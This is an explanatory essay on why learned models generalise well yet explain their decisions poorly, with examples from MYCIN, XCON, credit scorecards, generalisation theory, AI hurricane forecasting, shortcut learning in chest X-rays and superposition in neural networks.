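# Why Learned Models Generalise Well but Explain Their Decisions Poorly

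## What changes when a system learns its decisions instead of following written rules?

A rule-based system makes decisions by applying conditions that people have written, such as "refuse anyone with a recent default". A learned model is a function from inputs to outputs whose internal numbers, or parameters, a computer has set by fitting them to examples, a process called training. Each input variable, such as income or age, is called a feature. Expert systems, which were rule-based programs meant to match a specialist's judgement, dominated artificial intelligence in the 1980s. Learned models have since taken over most of the field, because they can handle cases that nobody wrote a rule for and because engineers can retrain them when new data arrives. But an expert system could print the rules behind its advice, and many learned models offer no comparable explanation. A research field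 known as explainable AI, or interpretable machine learning, has developed to address this problem.

### One loan, two banks

A loan applicant has held the same job for five years and defaulted on a credit card fourteen months ago. At one bank, a credit officer has written a rule to approve anyone with a steady income and no default in the past two years. The bank's program applies the rule and refuses the loan. If the applicant asks why, the bank can name the condition that failed, and the applicant can check it against the credit file. The bank can also say that the same application will pass in ten months if nothing else changes. The rule does not include the officer's reason for choosing two years instead of one.

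A second bank has trained a model on its past loans, each recorded with the borrower's features and whether the borrower repaid. The model gives this applicant an 83% chance of repayment, below the bank's cutoff of 85%, so this bank refuses the loan too. The bank can truthfully explain that the fitted function returned a number below the cutoff for these inputs, but that explanation is nearly useless. The default probably lowered the score, but by how much may depend on the applicant's age or the size of the loan. Statisticians call such a dependence an interaction, and with enough interactions, no single figure describes how much the default lowered the score.

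How hard a learned decision is to explain depends on the form of the model. Lenders have used learned scores for decades, and some of those scores are easy to read. The statistician Bruce Hoadley described one kind in a comment on Leo Breiman's *Statistical Modeling* (2001), a much-debated paper about how statisticians should work. These were the scorecards that the American credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac had built since the 1960s. A scorecard divides each characteristic of a borrower into intervals, assigns points to each interval, and adds up the points. The points come from data, but anyone can see which interval lost the applicant the most points. Statisticians now call this a generalised additive model (GAM), a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature. Hoadley reported that clients insisted on functions they could interpret, and that the company sometimes had to wait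 for lawyers and regulators to approve a scorecard.

So a learned model need not be a black box, meaning a model whose decisions people cannot follow by inspecting it. A scorecard is an interpretable model, one simple enough for people to follow how it reaches its output. Whether a model is interpretable depends partly on its size. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, count linear models and decision trees as interpretable, but note that a linear model with hundreds of features and complex interactions, or a very deep tree, is no longer easy to interpret.

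Suppose the economy shifts and many applicants now live on a string of short contracts. The officer at the first bank took "steady income" to mean a single employer, so the program will refuse all these people until somebody notices and rewrites the condition. The second bank's model will score them from the first day by extending whatever pattern it fitted to earlier borrowers, and the scores may or may not be accurate. To improve them, the bank needs to know how such loans turn out, so it must wait until enough have defaulted or been paid off.

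People at the second bank therefore still have work to do, and they have to repeat it. Hoadley pointed out that good results on a sample of today's borrowers do not guarantee good results on tomorrow's, and Fair, Isaac redeveloped some of its core products every 18 to 24 months. Its analysts had to collect the data, refit the model and check the result, but they did not have to work out the new condition themselves.

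### Traceability and adaptability

Traceability is the ability to follow a decision back through the steps, inputs and data that produced it. Some of these can remain traceable when others do not.

Preserving the inputs is the easy part. Either bank can store the application as it stood on the day of the decision, together with the version of the program that processed it, and rerun the case years later. This takes storage and disciplined record-keeping, but no insight into the model.

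The data behind a decision is harder to trace. A written rule comes from an officer, and perhaps a memo, but a learned score depends on all the past loans, since each could shift the parameters during training. The bank can keep the whole training set on file and still not know which loans mattered for this applicant.

Learned models mainly lose the reasoning steps. The second bank could log every multiplication, but the log would lack any intermediate result that a credit officer would recognise, such as "this income is steady". *Scope and Sense of Explainability for AI-Systems* (Leventi-Peetz, Östreich and colleagues, 2021) draws a similar contrast. Builders of rule-based systems explained a decision by displaying the inference rules that had led to it. A neural network, which is a learned model made of many simple numerical units connected in layers, can have millions of parameters, which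 in practice makes its internal processes untraceable, even though training is a deterministic procedure. Post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after training, are an attempt at a substitute for the missing reasoning steps.

Adaptability also has two parts: handling unseen cases and changing in response to new data. The usual measure of the first is generalisation, which is accuracy on cases that were not in the training data. A model can generalise well without being updated, as when a bank leaves a good model untouched for years. People may revise a rule base every week, which is similar to changing in response to new data, but it will still give no sensible answer for a case they did not think of.

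### MYCIN and the trace of a decision

MYCIN is the best-known example of how written rules let a program explain its decisions. Researchers at Stanford built it in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections and the drugs to treat them. One of its rules, Rule 009, reads roughly as follows: if the organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard laboratory stain) and round in shape, there is strongly suggestive evidence, 0.8, that it is *Neisseria*. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, which measures how strongly to believe the conclusion when the conditions definitely hold. The program worked backwards from its goal. To identify an organism, it looked up the rules that could conclude an identity, turned their conditions into subgoals, and asked the doctor a question when it needed a fact.

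When MYCIN asked a question, the doctor could type WHY instead of answering. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues) reproduces a session in which the fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. When the doctor typed WHY, MYCIN printed its current goal, which was to find the category of the organism, and Rule 037, which linked the question to that goal. It listed three of the rule's conditions as already established, namely that the organism was gram-negative, rod-shaped, and able to live with or without oxygen. Under the rule, if the infection had also started outside the hospital, there was strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of bacteria. A second WHY gave the higher-level reason, which was that Rule 003 used the category to determine the organism's identity.

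HOW worked in the opposite direction, tracing a conclusion back to its grounds. When the doctor asked how MYCIN had established the organism's oxygen requirement, the program cited Rule 027. For the stain, it replied "You said so" and pointed to question 11. Every chain of HOWs ended in a rule or in something the doctor had typed.

Two design choices made these commands possible. MYCIN kept a history tree in which each node was a goal, stored with the questions the program had asked and the rules it had tried in pursuit of that goal. The tree also recorded why a rule had failed (in the published example, Rule 009 failed at its first condition), so the program could answer questions about what it had *not* concluded as well as what it had. Its builders also composed all the rules from about 60 basic functions, each with a template for turning it into English. The explanation facility read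 the same rules that had produced the advice, so its explanations could hardly differ from the program's actual reasoning.

MYCIN's advice was also good. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, first published in 1979, Yu, Fagan and colleagues gathered ten prescriptions for each of ten difficult meningitis cases. One came from MYCIN, one was the treatment the patient had received, and the rest came from five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all hundred prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that a computer program was involved.

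The judges rated 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable. The five faculty specialists averaged 55.5%, ranging from 42.5% to 62.5%, and the student scored 30%. MYCIN also never failed to cover a treatable pathogen. Some of its developers helped run the test, but the blinding addresses most of that concern, and a physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods had picked the cases. The small sample is a bigger weakness, which Yu and colleagues acknowledged. MYCIN beat the best faculty member by two ratings out of eighty, which supports little more than the claim that it matched specialists on this task. The judges also rated only the prescriptions, and the study did not test whether the explanations helped a doctor catch a mistake.

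### What the rules left out

MYCIN's explanations showed their limits when William Clancey, a member of the MYCIN group, tried to teach medical students with them. His tutoring program, GUIDON, reused MYCIN's rules as course material, assuming that learners would understand rules that came from experts. In a 1983 article, later edited as *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, he reported that the explanation facility could do little for students.

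His simplest example is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to patients under eight years old. The drug binds in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth, but the rule base does not include that reason. MYCIN could cite the rule and show how it had established the patient's age, but it could not explain why age mattered. A second rule links steroid drugs to certain bacteria as the cause of a meningitis. It also omits the medical justification, which is that steroids weaken the immune response, so organisms already living in the body can cause an infection.

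The reasons for the order of MYCIN's steps were no better documented. Sometimes a rule's author had deliberately arranged the conditions so that the program checked whether the patient had meningitis before checking whether it was bacterial, but left no record of why. In other cases the order had no medical reason, because MYCIN tried the rules for a given goal in numerical order, the order in which people had entered them. A student who wondered why one question came before another might have been looking for a medical strategy that didn't exist.

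When Clancey and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often could not, or answered slowly and tentatively. Clancey did not think the doctors had been careless, because experts skip intermediate steps that are the same from one patient to the next. Ten years later, he recalled labelling his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", and decided it would have been more accurate to call it a set of representations of what three particular doctors knew.

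This finding lowers the standard that learned models supposedly fail to meet. A rule-based system can show every condition it applied, such as the first bank's two-year limit, but not why those conditions are the right ones, unless somebody has recorded the reasons. The bank can still ask the officer about the limit, and a pharmacologist can explain the tetracycline rule. But nobody chose the individual parameters of the second bank's model. Each has its value because that value helped the model fit past loans, and there is often no further reason.

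### XCON and the cost of keeping rules current

Yu and colleagues attributed MYCIN's strong showing partly to how up to date it was. In one case the best treatment was a drug combination that only recent issues of specialist journals had recommended, and the rules already included it because someone had read the journals and typed it in. Updating rules by hand is manageable for a research project in one area of medicine, but the manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) found out how much work it takes in a business where the facts change constantly.

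DEC sold computers to order, and its program R1, later known as XCON, checked each customer's purchase order for missing or incompatible parts and drew diagrams of how to fit the pieces together. A typical system had about 90 components, according to McDermott's *The Formative Years*. DEC's manufacturing organisation began using the program regularly in January 1980. It was a commercial success for rule-based AI, and it kept growing. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) reported in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that it had 6,200 rules after seven years and that about half of them changed every year.

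Changing half of 6,200 rules a year means changing 3,100, or roughly a dozen every working day. New products kept arriving, and each change had to fit with thousands of existing rules. Soloway and colleagues wrote that the program still performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder and harder to change. Wright (1993) cites a similar estimate from DEC, that 40 to 50% of the product knowledge changed each year, and calls the effort of keeping the rules current, consistent and valid the most serious drawback of the approach. To address this, DEC designed a new rule language, RIME, and rewrote the system in it. This could make each edit easier, but people still had to supply just as many new facts about computers.

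### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

The people who wrote XCON's rules at least knew what to write, since DEC designed the computers. In many fields, experts cannot state what they know, as Clancey had seen with his physicians, or the full set of rules would be too large for anyone to write. Getting expertise out of people and into a program was slow and laborious, and builders of expert systems called this problem the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

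Hüllermeier (2017), in *From knowledge-based to data-driven modeling of fuzzy rule-based systems*, gives an example that uses "fuzzy" rules, which have graded terms such as "high temperature" instead of sharp limits. A textile expert needed eight rules to describe how the colour of dyed polyester depends on temperature, time and dye concentration. Each rule covers only a small region of the possible inputs, so the number of rules tends to grow exponentially with the number of inputs. If every input can be low, medium or high, then *d* inputs allow 3^*d* combinations, which is 27 for three inputs and 59,049 for ten. A modern data set may have hundreds of inputs, far too many for an expert to cover by writing rules by hand. Hüllermeier also notes that a person cannot keep a model current when data arrives as a continuous stream.

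For some tasks, writing the rules is impossible even in principle, or nearly so. Leventi-Peetz and colleagues mention detecting cancer in medical images, where nobody can write explicit conditions that identify a tumour. A radiologist can label thousands of scans, though, and a computer can fit a model to the labels. Examples are much easier to obtain than rules in such cases, and this was the main reason the field moved from writing rules to learning from data.

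Hüllermeier is sceptical that having a computer learn rules in readable form from data would solve the problem. Learned rules tend to be numerous, they interact, and their terms may not match any concept a person uses, because the fitting procedure chose them for accuracy. The human expert now reads the model instead of writing it. If that is right, MYCIN's rules owed much of their clarity to the people who wrote them, and less to the IF–THEN format than its admirers supposed.

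### Breiman's two cultures

Statisticians had been fitting models to data since the early nineteenth century, long before the first expert systems, and they faced their own version of the choice. Breiman, who had worked for years as a consultant before joining the statistics department at Berkeley, divided the profession into two cultures. Both learn from data, unlike MYCIN and XCON, but they differ in how much a person decides before the fitting starts.

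Members of the data modelling culture first assume a form for the process that generated the data. A common choice is the linear model, *y* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*ₘ*x*ₘ + noise, in which each feature *x* has one coefficient *b*. They then estimate the coefficients and interpret them as a description of the world. Breiman estimated that 98% of statisticians worked this way. He objected that their conclusions are about the model's mechanism, not nature's, and that people seldom checked whether the two were similar.

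The algorithmic modelling culture, to which he assigned the other 2%, treats nature's mechanism as unknown. Its members look for any function that predicts *y* well for new values of *x*, and they judge it on a test set, which is data kept out of training. In one of Breiman's consulting projects, the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to know whether a chemical compound contained chlorine, based on a laboratory measurement called a mass spectrum. The agency had 30,000 compounds of known structure, and Breiman's team used 25,000 for training and held back 5,000. The team used what chemists knew about chlorine to write 1,500 yes–no questions about a spectrum. A computer then selected questions and arranged them into a decision tree, in which each answer determines the next question. The tree was right about 95% of the time, both for compounds with chlorine and for those without.

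A tree like that is a learned model whose path a person can follow. Breiman once showed a group of Colorado judges another tree, about delays in criminal trials. One of its branches separated out a district with especially long delays, and afterwards he heard one judge tell another that he had always known that district was dragging its feet. Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction.

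His preferred method was the random forest, which grows many trees, with some randomness in each, and takes a vote of their predictions. The forest cut the error rate from 5.9% to 2.9% on a breast cancer data set and from 12.4% to 3.4% on a letter recognition task, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% on a diabetes data set. He graded forests A+ for prediction and F for interpretability, because nobody can follow a plurality vote of a hundred trees the way the judges had followed a single tree.

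Breiman concluded that accuracy and simplicity conflict in prediction, and he advised pursuing accuracy first and trying to understand the model afterwards. Biostatisticians had told him that doctors could interpret a conventional statistical model and would choose it over a more accurate black box. Breiman thought the goal should instead be reliable information about the disease, and that a simple model that predicts badly is a poor source of it. Hoadley replied that Fair, Isaac's scorecards were both very accurate and interpretable. Researchers still dispute how often a black box is more accurate.

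## Why can learned models handle cases that no rule foresaw?

Breiman judged models by their error on a test set. A low test error is evidence that a model generalises, but it does not explain how a function fitted to old cases can be right about new ones. A decades-old statistical guarantee explains part of this. The rest, which concerns large neural networks, is still in dispute.

### Fitting by minimising error

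*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) illustrates learning from examples with mangoes at a market. A buyer scores each mango for colour, from 0 (dark green) to 1 (dark brown), and for softness, from 0 (rock hard) to 1 (mushy), then tastes it and records whether it was good. The two scores make each mango a point in a square. A very simple model is a straight line across the square that predicts "good" on one side and "bad" on the other. Its training error is the fraction of tasted mangoes on the wrong side, and fitting means moving the line until that fraction is as small as possible.

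A neural network has too many parameters to adjust by hand, so engineers use stochastic gradient descent. The computer takes a small batch of examples, measures how wrong the network's outputs are, and calculates for each parameter whether raising or lowering it would reduce the error. It then changes each parameter slightly in that direction and repeats the process with another batch.

The fitted line classifies every point in the square, including combinations of colour and softness the buyer has never tasted. But countless crooked boundaries would separate the same tasted mangoes perfectly and give different predictions for the next one, so low training error is little evidence that a boundary will classify new mangoes correctly unless something narrows the choice of boundaries.

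### A guarantee for models of any form

The simplest way to narrow it is to fix a finite list of candidate models, *H*, before looking at the data. Any one candidate's training error is an average over *n* examples, much like the share of heads in *n* coin tosses. If the examples are independent draws from the same source as the future cases, this average is unlikely to be far from the true error, which is the model's error rate over everything the source could produce. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the true error exceeds the training error by more than ε is at most e^(−2*n*ε²).

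But fitting selects the candidate that looks best, and in a long list some bad model may look good by luck. To allow for this, add up the probabilities for all |*H*| candidates. The chance that any of them is misleading by more than ε is then at most |*H*|e^(−2*n*ε²). Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the list satisfies

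true error ≤ training error + √((ln|*H*| + ln(1/δ)) / (2*n*)).

Suppose the second bank has 100,000 past loans and considers only models that it can describe in 1,000 bits. There are 2^1000 of these, a number with 302 digits, but its natural logarithm is only about 693. With δ = 0.05, the other term is ln 20, or about 3. The margin is √(696/200,000), or about 0.059. If the chosen model misclassifies 8% of past loans, the bank can be 95% confident that it will misclassify no more than about 14% of new ones.

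The model doesn't have to be readable for this calculation to hold. The margin would be the same whether the 1,000 bits encoded a short list of credit rules or a jumble of arithmetic. Sterkenburg and colleagues make a similar point about the wider theory, where the simplicity that matters is that of the whole class of candidates. A small class gets the full guarantee even if every model in it is complicated. A short formula may get no guarantee, because a family of curves as simple to write as sin(α*x*), with a single adjustable parameter, has infinite capacity, which is the theory's measure of how freely a class can fit arbitrary data.

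The bound applies only if new cases come from the same source as the old ones. It covers an applicant whose combination of age, income and debts has never occurred before, provided such people apply at the usual rate. If the economy shifts and half the bank's applicants now work on short contracts, the bound no longer applies.

### Networks that can memorise

The bound seems to be useless for large neural networks. One of the networks in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) had 1,649,402 parameters, or about 53 million bits at 32 bits per parameter. With 50,000 training images, the margin comes to about 19, but an error rate cannot exceed 1. Networks like this still did well on new images. A natural guess was that training could reach only a small, simple subset of the functions the network could represent.

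Zhang and colleagues tested that guess by giving every training image a random label, which left no real relationship between images and labels to learn. They used CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as frogs and trucks. The network still reached 100% accuracy on the training set, but scored 9.78% on the test images, about what chance would give. The same network trained on the true labels also reached 100% on the training set, and scored between 86% and 89% on the test images, depending on the settings. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 categories, a network fitted 95.2% of a million random labels.

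So the network could memorise, and training could find the parameters to do it. The usual precautions against memorising did not explain the good results either. Removing both the penalty on large parameters and the random cropping of images lowered test accuracy on true labels only from 89.05% to 85.75%. In 2016 many researchers took this to mean that the theory of generalisation needed replacing.

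### Soft preferences for simple solutions

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) argues that a model flexible enough to fit pure noise can still generalise well, as long as training favours simpler solutions among those that fit the data equally well. Wilson calls this preference a soft inductive bias, in contrast to a hard limit on what the model can represent.

Wilson's example is a polynomial, a sum of powers of *x*. He allows many powers but adds a penalty that grows with the power, whereas the traditional advice is to allow only a few, because a curve with many can wiggle through every data point. With the penalty, the fit is close to a line if the data lie on a line, and it uses higher powers only when the data can't be fitted well without them. In his simulations, a 15th-order polynomial with this penalty did at least as well as both a second-order polynomial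 and an unpenalised 15th-order one at every training set size. A 150th-order version could fit pure noise perfectly and still gave reasonable curves for structured data.

The same idea repairs the bound. We give each model *h* a weight *P*(*h*) before seeing the data, with the weights adding up to at most 1, and replace ln|*H*| with ln(1/*P*(*h*)). Equal weights give the earlier formula. If the weight halves with every extra bit needed to describe a model, the margin depends on how far the fitted network can be compressed rather than on how many networks were possible. Wilson cites a calculation of this kind that puts the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of parameters below 16.6%, with at least 95% probability.

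A network that has memorised random labels has no such guarantee. Random labels have no pattern, so recording 50,000 of them in ten classes takes about 3.3 bits each, or 166,000 bits in total. That alone makes the margin about 1.07. The weighted bound can therefore distinguish the two networks in the random-label experiment, unlike the original bound.

Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this argument relies too heavily on the word "simplicity". How short a model's description is depends on the language used to describe it, and they know of no theorem that links an individual model's simplicity to good generalisation without a further assumption about the problem. The compression bounds are tight only when the models that fit the data are compressible. Wilson's guarantee still holds for any weights fixed in advance, but it doesn't explain why short descriptions should fit photographs or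 loan records. Sterkenburg and colleagues also cite research by Teney and colleagues, which found that standard networks' preference for simplicity suits image classification but not every task. One exception is data in tables, such as a bank's records.

### Where the preference comes from

Ordinary neural networks tend towards simple solutions although nobody designed them to, and researchers disagree about why. One possibility is that good solutions are more common. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) proved a version of this for a network chosen at random, without gradient descent, from all those that fit the training data. If some small network of width *w* and depth *d* explains the data, then a random large network of width *W* and depth *D* will usually generalise too, with an error that shrinks roughly as *wdWD*/*n*, where *n* is the number of training examples. This is because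 the large network has many settings that reproduce the small one, and they vastly outnumber the settings that fit the examples but fail elsewhere. A weaker guarantee holds when some of the training labels are wrong.

Nobody could run that procedure on a network of practical size, but *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) estimated what it would do on small ones. The networks had between 76,000 and 152,000 parameters, each of which could take only two values, and learned to classify handwritten digits or items of clothing from 30, 300 or 600 images. Gradient descent gave better test accuracy than random choice, but its advantage generally shrank as the training set grew. Even 600 images is a tiny training set by current standards, so the trend is more informative than the figures.

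*A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (Litman and Guo, 2026) gives the training process a much larger role. Patterns shared by many examples push the parameters in the same direction step after step, so their effects add up, while the quirks of individual examples push in varying directions and largely cancel out. Litman and Guo also prove that errors in certain directions, which training barely changes, cannot affect the prediction for any new input, so noise that ends up there is harmless. Both accounts may be partly right, since Pakman and colleagues found that the training method matters most when data is scarce. But both are about a network's average error, and neither would help the second bank tell an applicant why it refused the loan.

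### Forecasting hurricanes

Weather forecasting is a demanding test for learned models because the written rules are good. A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a grid and calculates how air, heat and moisture move between cells. People wrote its equations, as the officer at the first bank wrote the credit rule, but the laws of physics also apply to storms that nobody has seen. Official forecasts have relied on such models for decades.

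Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) describes WeatherNext, a learned competitor to physics-based models, trained on nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data and records of almost 5,000 past storms. On cyclones from 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts of a storm's path, strength and wind extent were on average as accurate as other models' two-day forecasts. Forecasters had previously needed coarse global physics-based models for the path and detailed local ones for the strength. Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at the US National Hurricane Center, published the results in *Nature* as *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*.

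The Center began using the model in its forecasts in 2025. Real-time results are the better evidence because data from a future storm cannot leak into training. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reported results for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September 2026. DeepMind's model predicted storm paths more accurately than any other publicly available model. For the second year in a row, it also beat the Center's official forecasts at most lead times, by as much as 30% at five days. It predicted storm strength about as accurately as the official forecast, but both were less accurate than HCCA, a method that combines several models and corrects their biases.

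James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, compiled these figures and also co-wrote the *Nature* paper, but storm positions are public record, so anyone can check the figures. A better reason for caution about the 30% is that the Center does not aim only for accuracy. Its forecasters knowingly give up some accuracy to keep their predictions steady, because officials cannot order and cancel an evacuation every six hours. Before Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September, DeepMind's forecasts had the smallest errors but at first shifted far more from one to the next than the Center's did.

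*How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana. DeepMind's model predicted landfall in the western Florida Panhandle from the start, and the storm came ashore there, near Destin. Nobody had written a rule for Isaias, and its exact conditions were not in the training data.

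WeatherNext forecasts a storm's strength accurately from data with a resolution of 28 by 28 kilometres, and a smaller version also does well at 111 by 111 kilometres. Meteorologists had thought that such forecasts needed very fine grids. Google DeepMind cannot fully explain why the model succeeds with coarser data and calls the reason an open research question.

Not every learned model shares these strengths. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' AI model predicted storm paths well in 2025, but Lowry notes that its forecasts of storm strength were worse than historical averages. Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, report that AI weather models persistently tend to underestimate storm strength. Their correction cut the European model's error in strength to about a third for the 2025 storms.

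### Storms stronger than any in the training data

A learned model might do well on new storms because it has picked up something like the physics, or because it has seen enough similar storms. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025) reports an experiment designed to separate these explanations. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but so rare that the training data contains no example.

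Researchers trained several versions of FourCastNet, an AI weather model, on data from 1979 to 2015. One version had all the data, while another had every cyclone of Category 3 or above on the 1-to-5 scale removed. They then tested the versions on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. The version trained without strong cyclones could not forecast these storms accurately, so it had not learned to extrapolate from weak storms to strong ones. Yet its accuracy on global weather was about the same as the full version's, so average accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

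The researchers also trained versions without the strong storms of a single region, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. These versions showed some skill at forecasting Category 5 storms in that region. FourCastNet could therefore apply what it had learned about strong storms in one ocean to another, but it could not cope with storms stronger than any in its training data.

AI weather models can struggle with storms that take rare paths, as well as with storms of rare strength. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) examined Pangu-Weather, another early AI model, on storms from 2020 to 2024. Pangu-Weather predicted storm paths better than physics-based models overall, but did poorly on the few storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

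Newer models have narrowed the gap. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) compared three of them on 178 cyclones. The two in operational use improved on the European Centre's physics-based forecasts by a larger percentage near cyclones than over the whole globe. But the range of storm strengths they produced stayed close to that in ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather used in their training, even after further training on a different set of analyses. These models were trained on strong storms, so their good results do not contradict Sun and colleagues. Nobody yet knows how they would handle a storm well beyond anything on record. A physics-based model would at least apply the same equations to it.

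### Shortcut learning

A model can also fail on cases that look ordinary. Training reinforces any pattern that reduces error, even one unrelated to the task. If an irrelevant pattern is easier to learn than the relevant one, the model may rely on it, and a bias towards simple solutions makes this more likely. Researchers call this shortcut learning.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on X-rays from two institutions, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health. They measured accuracy as the probability that the network gave a higher score to a random X-ray with pneumonia than to a random one without, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Its accuracy was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two institutions, but 0.815 on X-rays from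 Indiana University.

The likely shortcut was identifying the hospital. About a third of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health, so the source of an image was a good clue to the diagnosis. Networks trained to identify the institution from an X-ray were right more than 99.9% of the time.

Zech and colleagues tested whether the difference in pneumonia rates mattered by selecting X-rays to control it. When the two training hospitals had the same rate, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new images from those hospitals. When one had ten times the rate of the other, the network's score on new images from those hospitals went up, but its score in Indiana did not. The shortcut raised the score on the usual test set because that set came from the same two hospitals as the training data.

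## Why is there no readable chain of reasons inside a learned model?

The researchers who tested the pneumonia network inferred its likely shortcut by varying the mix of X-rays and comparing the scores. They could also have recorded every calculation the network made for an image, but no line of that record would have read "this X-ray comes from Mount Sinai". Like the second bank's log of multiplications, the record would be complete, but its steps wouldn't correspond to concepts people reason with.

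### A complete trace that nobody can use

A neuron, the basic unit of a neural network, multiplies each number it receives by a parameter, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative totals with zero. If the second bank's model is a network, one line of its log for the refused applicant might be max(0, 0.42 × 0.9 − 1.07 × 0.3 + 0.2) = 0.257. An auditor with the stored parameters can recompute that line and every other line, and will get the same refusal.

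MYCIN's record also consisted of intermediate results, but each one was a statement about the patient. When the program reported that an organism was gram-negative, the doctor could check the laboratory result and object. Nobody can dispute the number 0.257 in this way, because it isn't a claim about the applicant. A learned model's record can also be too long to read in practice. The image network in the random-label experiment had 1,649,402 parameters, so reading one line per parameter, at one line a second without a break, would take about 19 days for a single decision.

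### Training rewards only the outputs

Gradient descent adjusts a network's parameters to reduce the error in its outputs. Suppose one layer of the bank's network holds two readable numbers, 0.9 for the steadiness of the applicant's income and 0.3 for the burden of existing debts. An engineer could replace them with their sum, 1.2, and their difference, 0.6, and adjust the next layer to undo the change. Since (1.2 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.9 and (1.2 − 0.6) / 2 = 0.3, every output would stay the same. The readable and scrambled networks have the same training error, so reducing that error does not favour the readable one.

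*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) makes this argument about word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a language model. The argument does not apply where a network uses a ReLU, because a ReLU acts on each neuron's total separately, and mixing the totals beforehand would change the outputs. This gives neurons some tendency to line up with single concepts, but only as a side effect of the network's design.

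If networks are hard to read partly because they aren't trained to be readable, then training them to be readable should help. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) tests this on transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The researchers forced most of the parameters to zero during training, then looked for the smallest set of connections that could still perform each of several simple tasks. These sets were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted text about equally well. However, for a network of a given size, forcing more parameters to zero made it less capable.

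A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined parameters one at a time. Many of the nonzero parameters in the sparse networks could be explained individually, which was not true of ordinary networks. So the form of a network's internal steps depends on how people train it, and the usual method does little to control that form.

### Interactions

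People tend to give reasons as a list, such as "the default lowered your score by twelve points, and the short job history lowered it by five". A scorecard produces such a list because it adds up one contribution per feature. Even a single neuron in a network can prevent this, because one feature's effect can depend on another. For example, a neuron might compute max(0, default + large loan − 1), where each input is 1 for yes and 0 for no. A default then raises the output from 0 to 1 if the applicant wants a large loan, but changes nothing if they want a small one.

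Rules can also contain interactions, as in MYCIN's Rule 037, which required several conditions to hold at once. Doctors could still follow that rule, but a person had chosen its few conditions, whereas a network can combine any of its inputs, to any degree. Twenty inputs form 190 pairs and more than a million possible groups, and each further layer mixes the combinations from the layer before.

### Superposition

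A third obstacle is that a network may store more concepts than it has places to put them. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition. They demonstrated it with toy networks that had to squeeze several concepts into a smaller set of internal numbers and then recover them. (Interpretability researchers usually call such concepts "features", the word statisticians use for input variables.)

In the simplest case, five concepts share two internal numbers. Each concept is a direction in a plane, and the network can space the directions 72° apart, like the corners of a regular pentagon. If every direction has length 1, concept 1 is the pair (1, 0), concept 2 is roughly (0.31, 0.95), concept 3 is roughly (−0.81, 0.59), and so on round the circle. When several concepts are active, the network stores the sum of their pairs. To read a concept back, it multiplies the first number of the stored pair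 by the first number of that concept's pair, does the same with the second numbers, and adds the two products. This gives the following readings.

| Active concepts | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

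When only concept 1 is active, its neighbours also give a false reading of 0.31. The network can remove it by subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting anything negative to zero, which leaves 0.69 for concept 1 and zero for the rest. The toy network computes ReLU(WᵀW*x* + *b*), where W stores the concepts, Wᵀ reads them back and *b* is the amount added to each reading, here −0.31. *Math for AI safety* (2026) uses the case in the second row, where interference raises the reading for concept 1 from 1 to 1.31. That error is tolerable, but the one in the third row is worse. After the subtraction, both active concepts read zero and the only remaining signal is for concept 2, which is absent.

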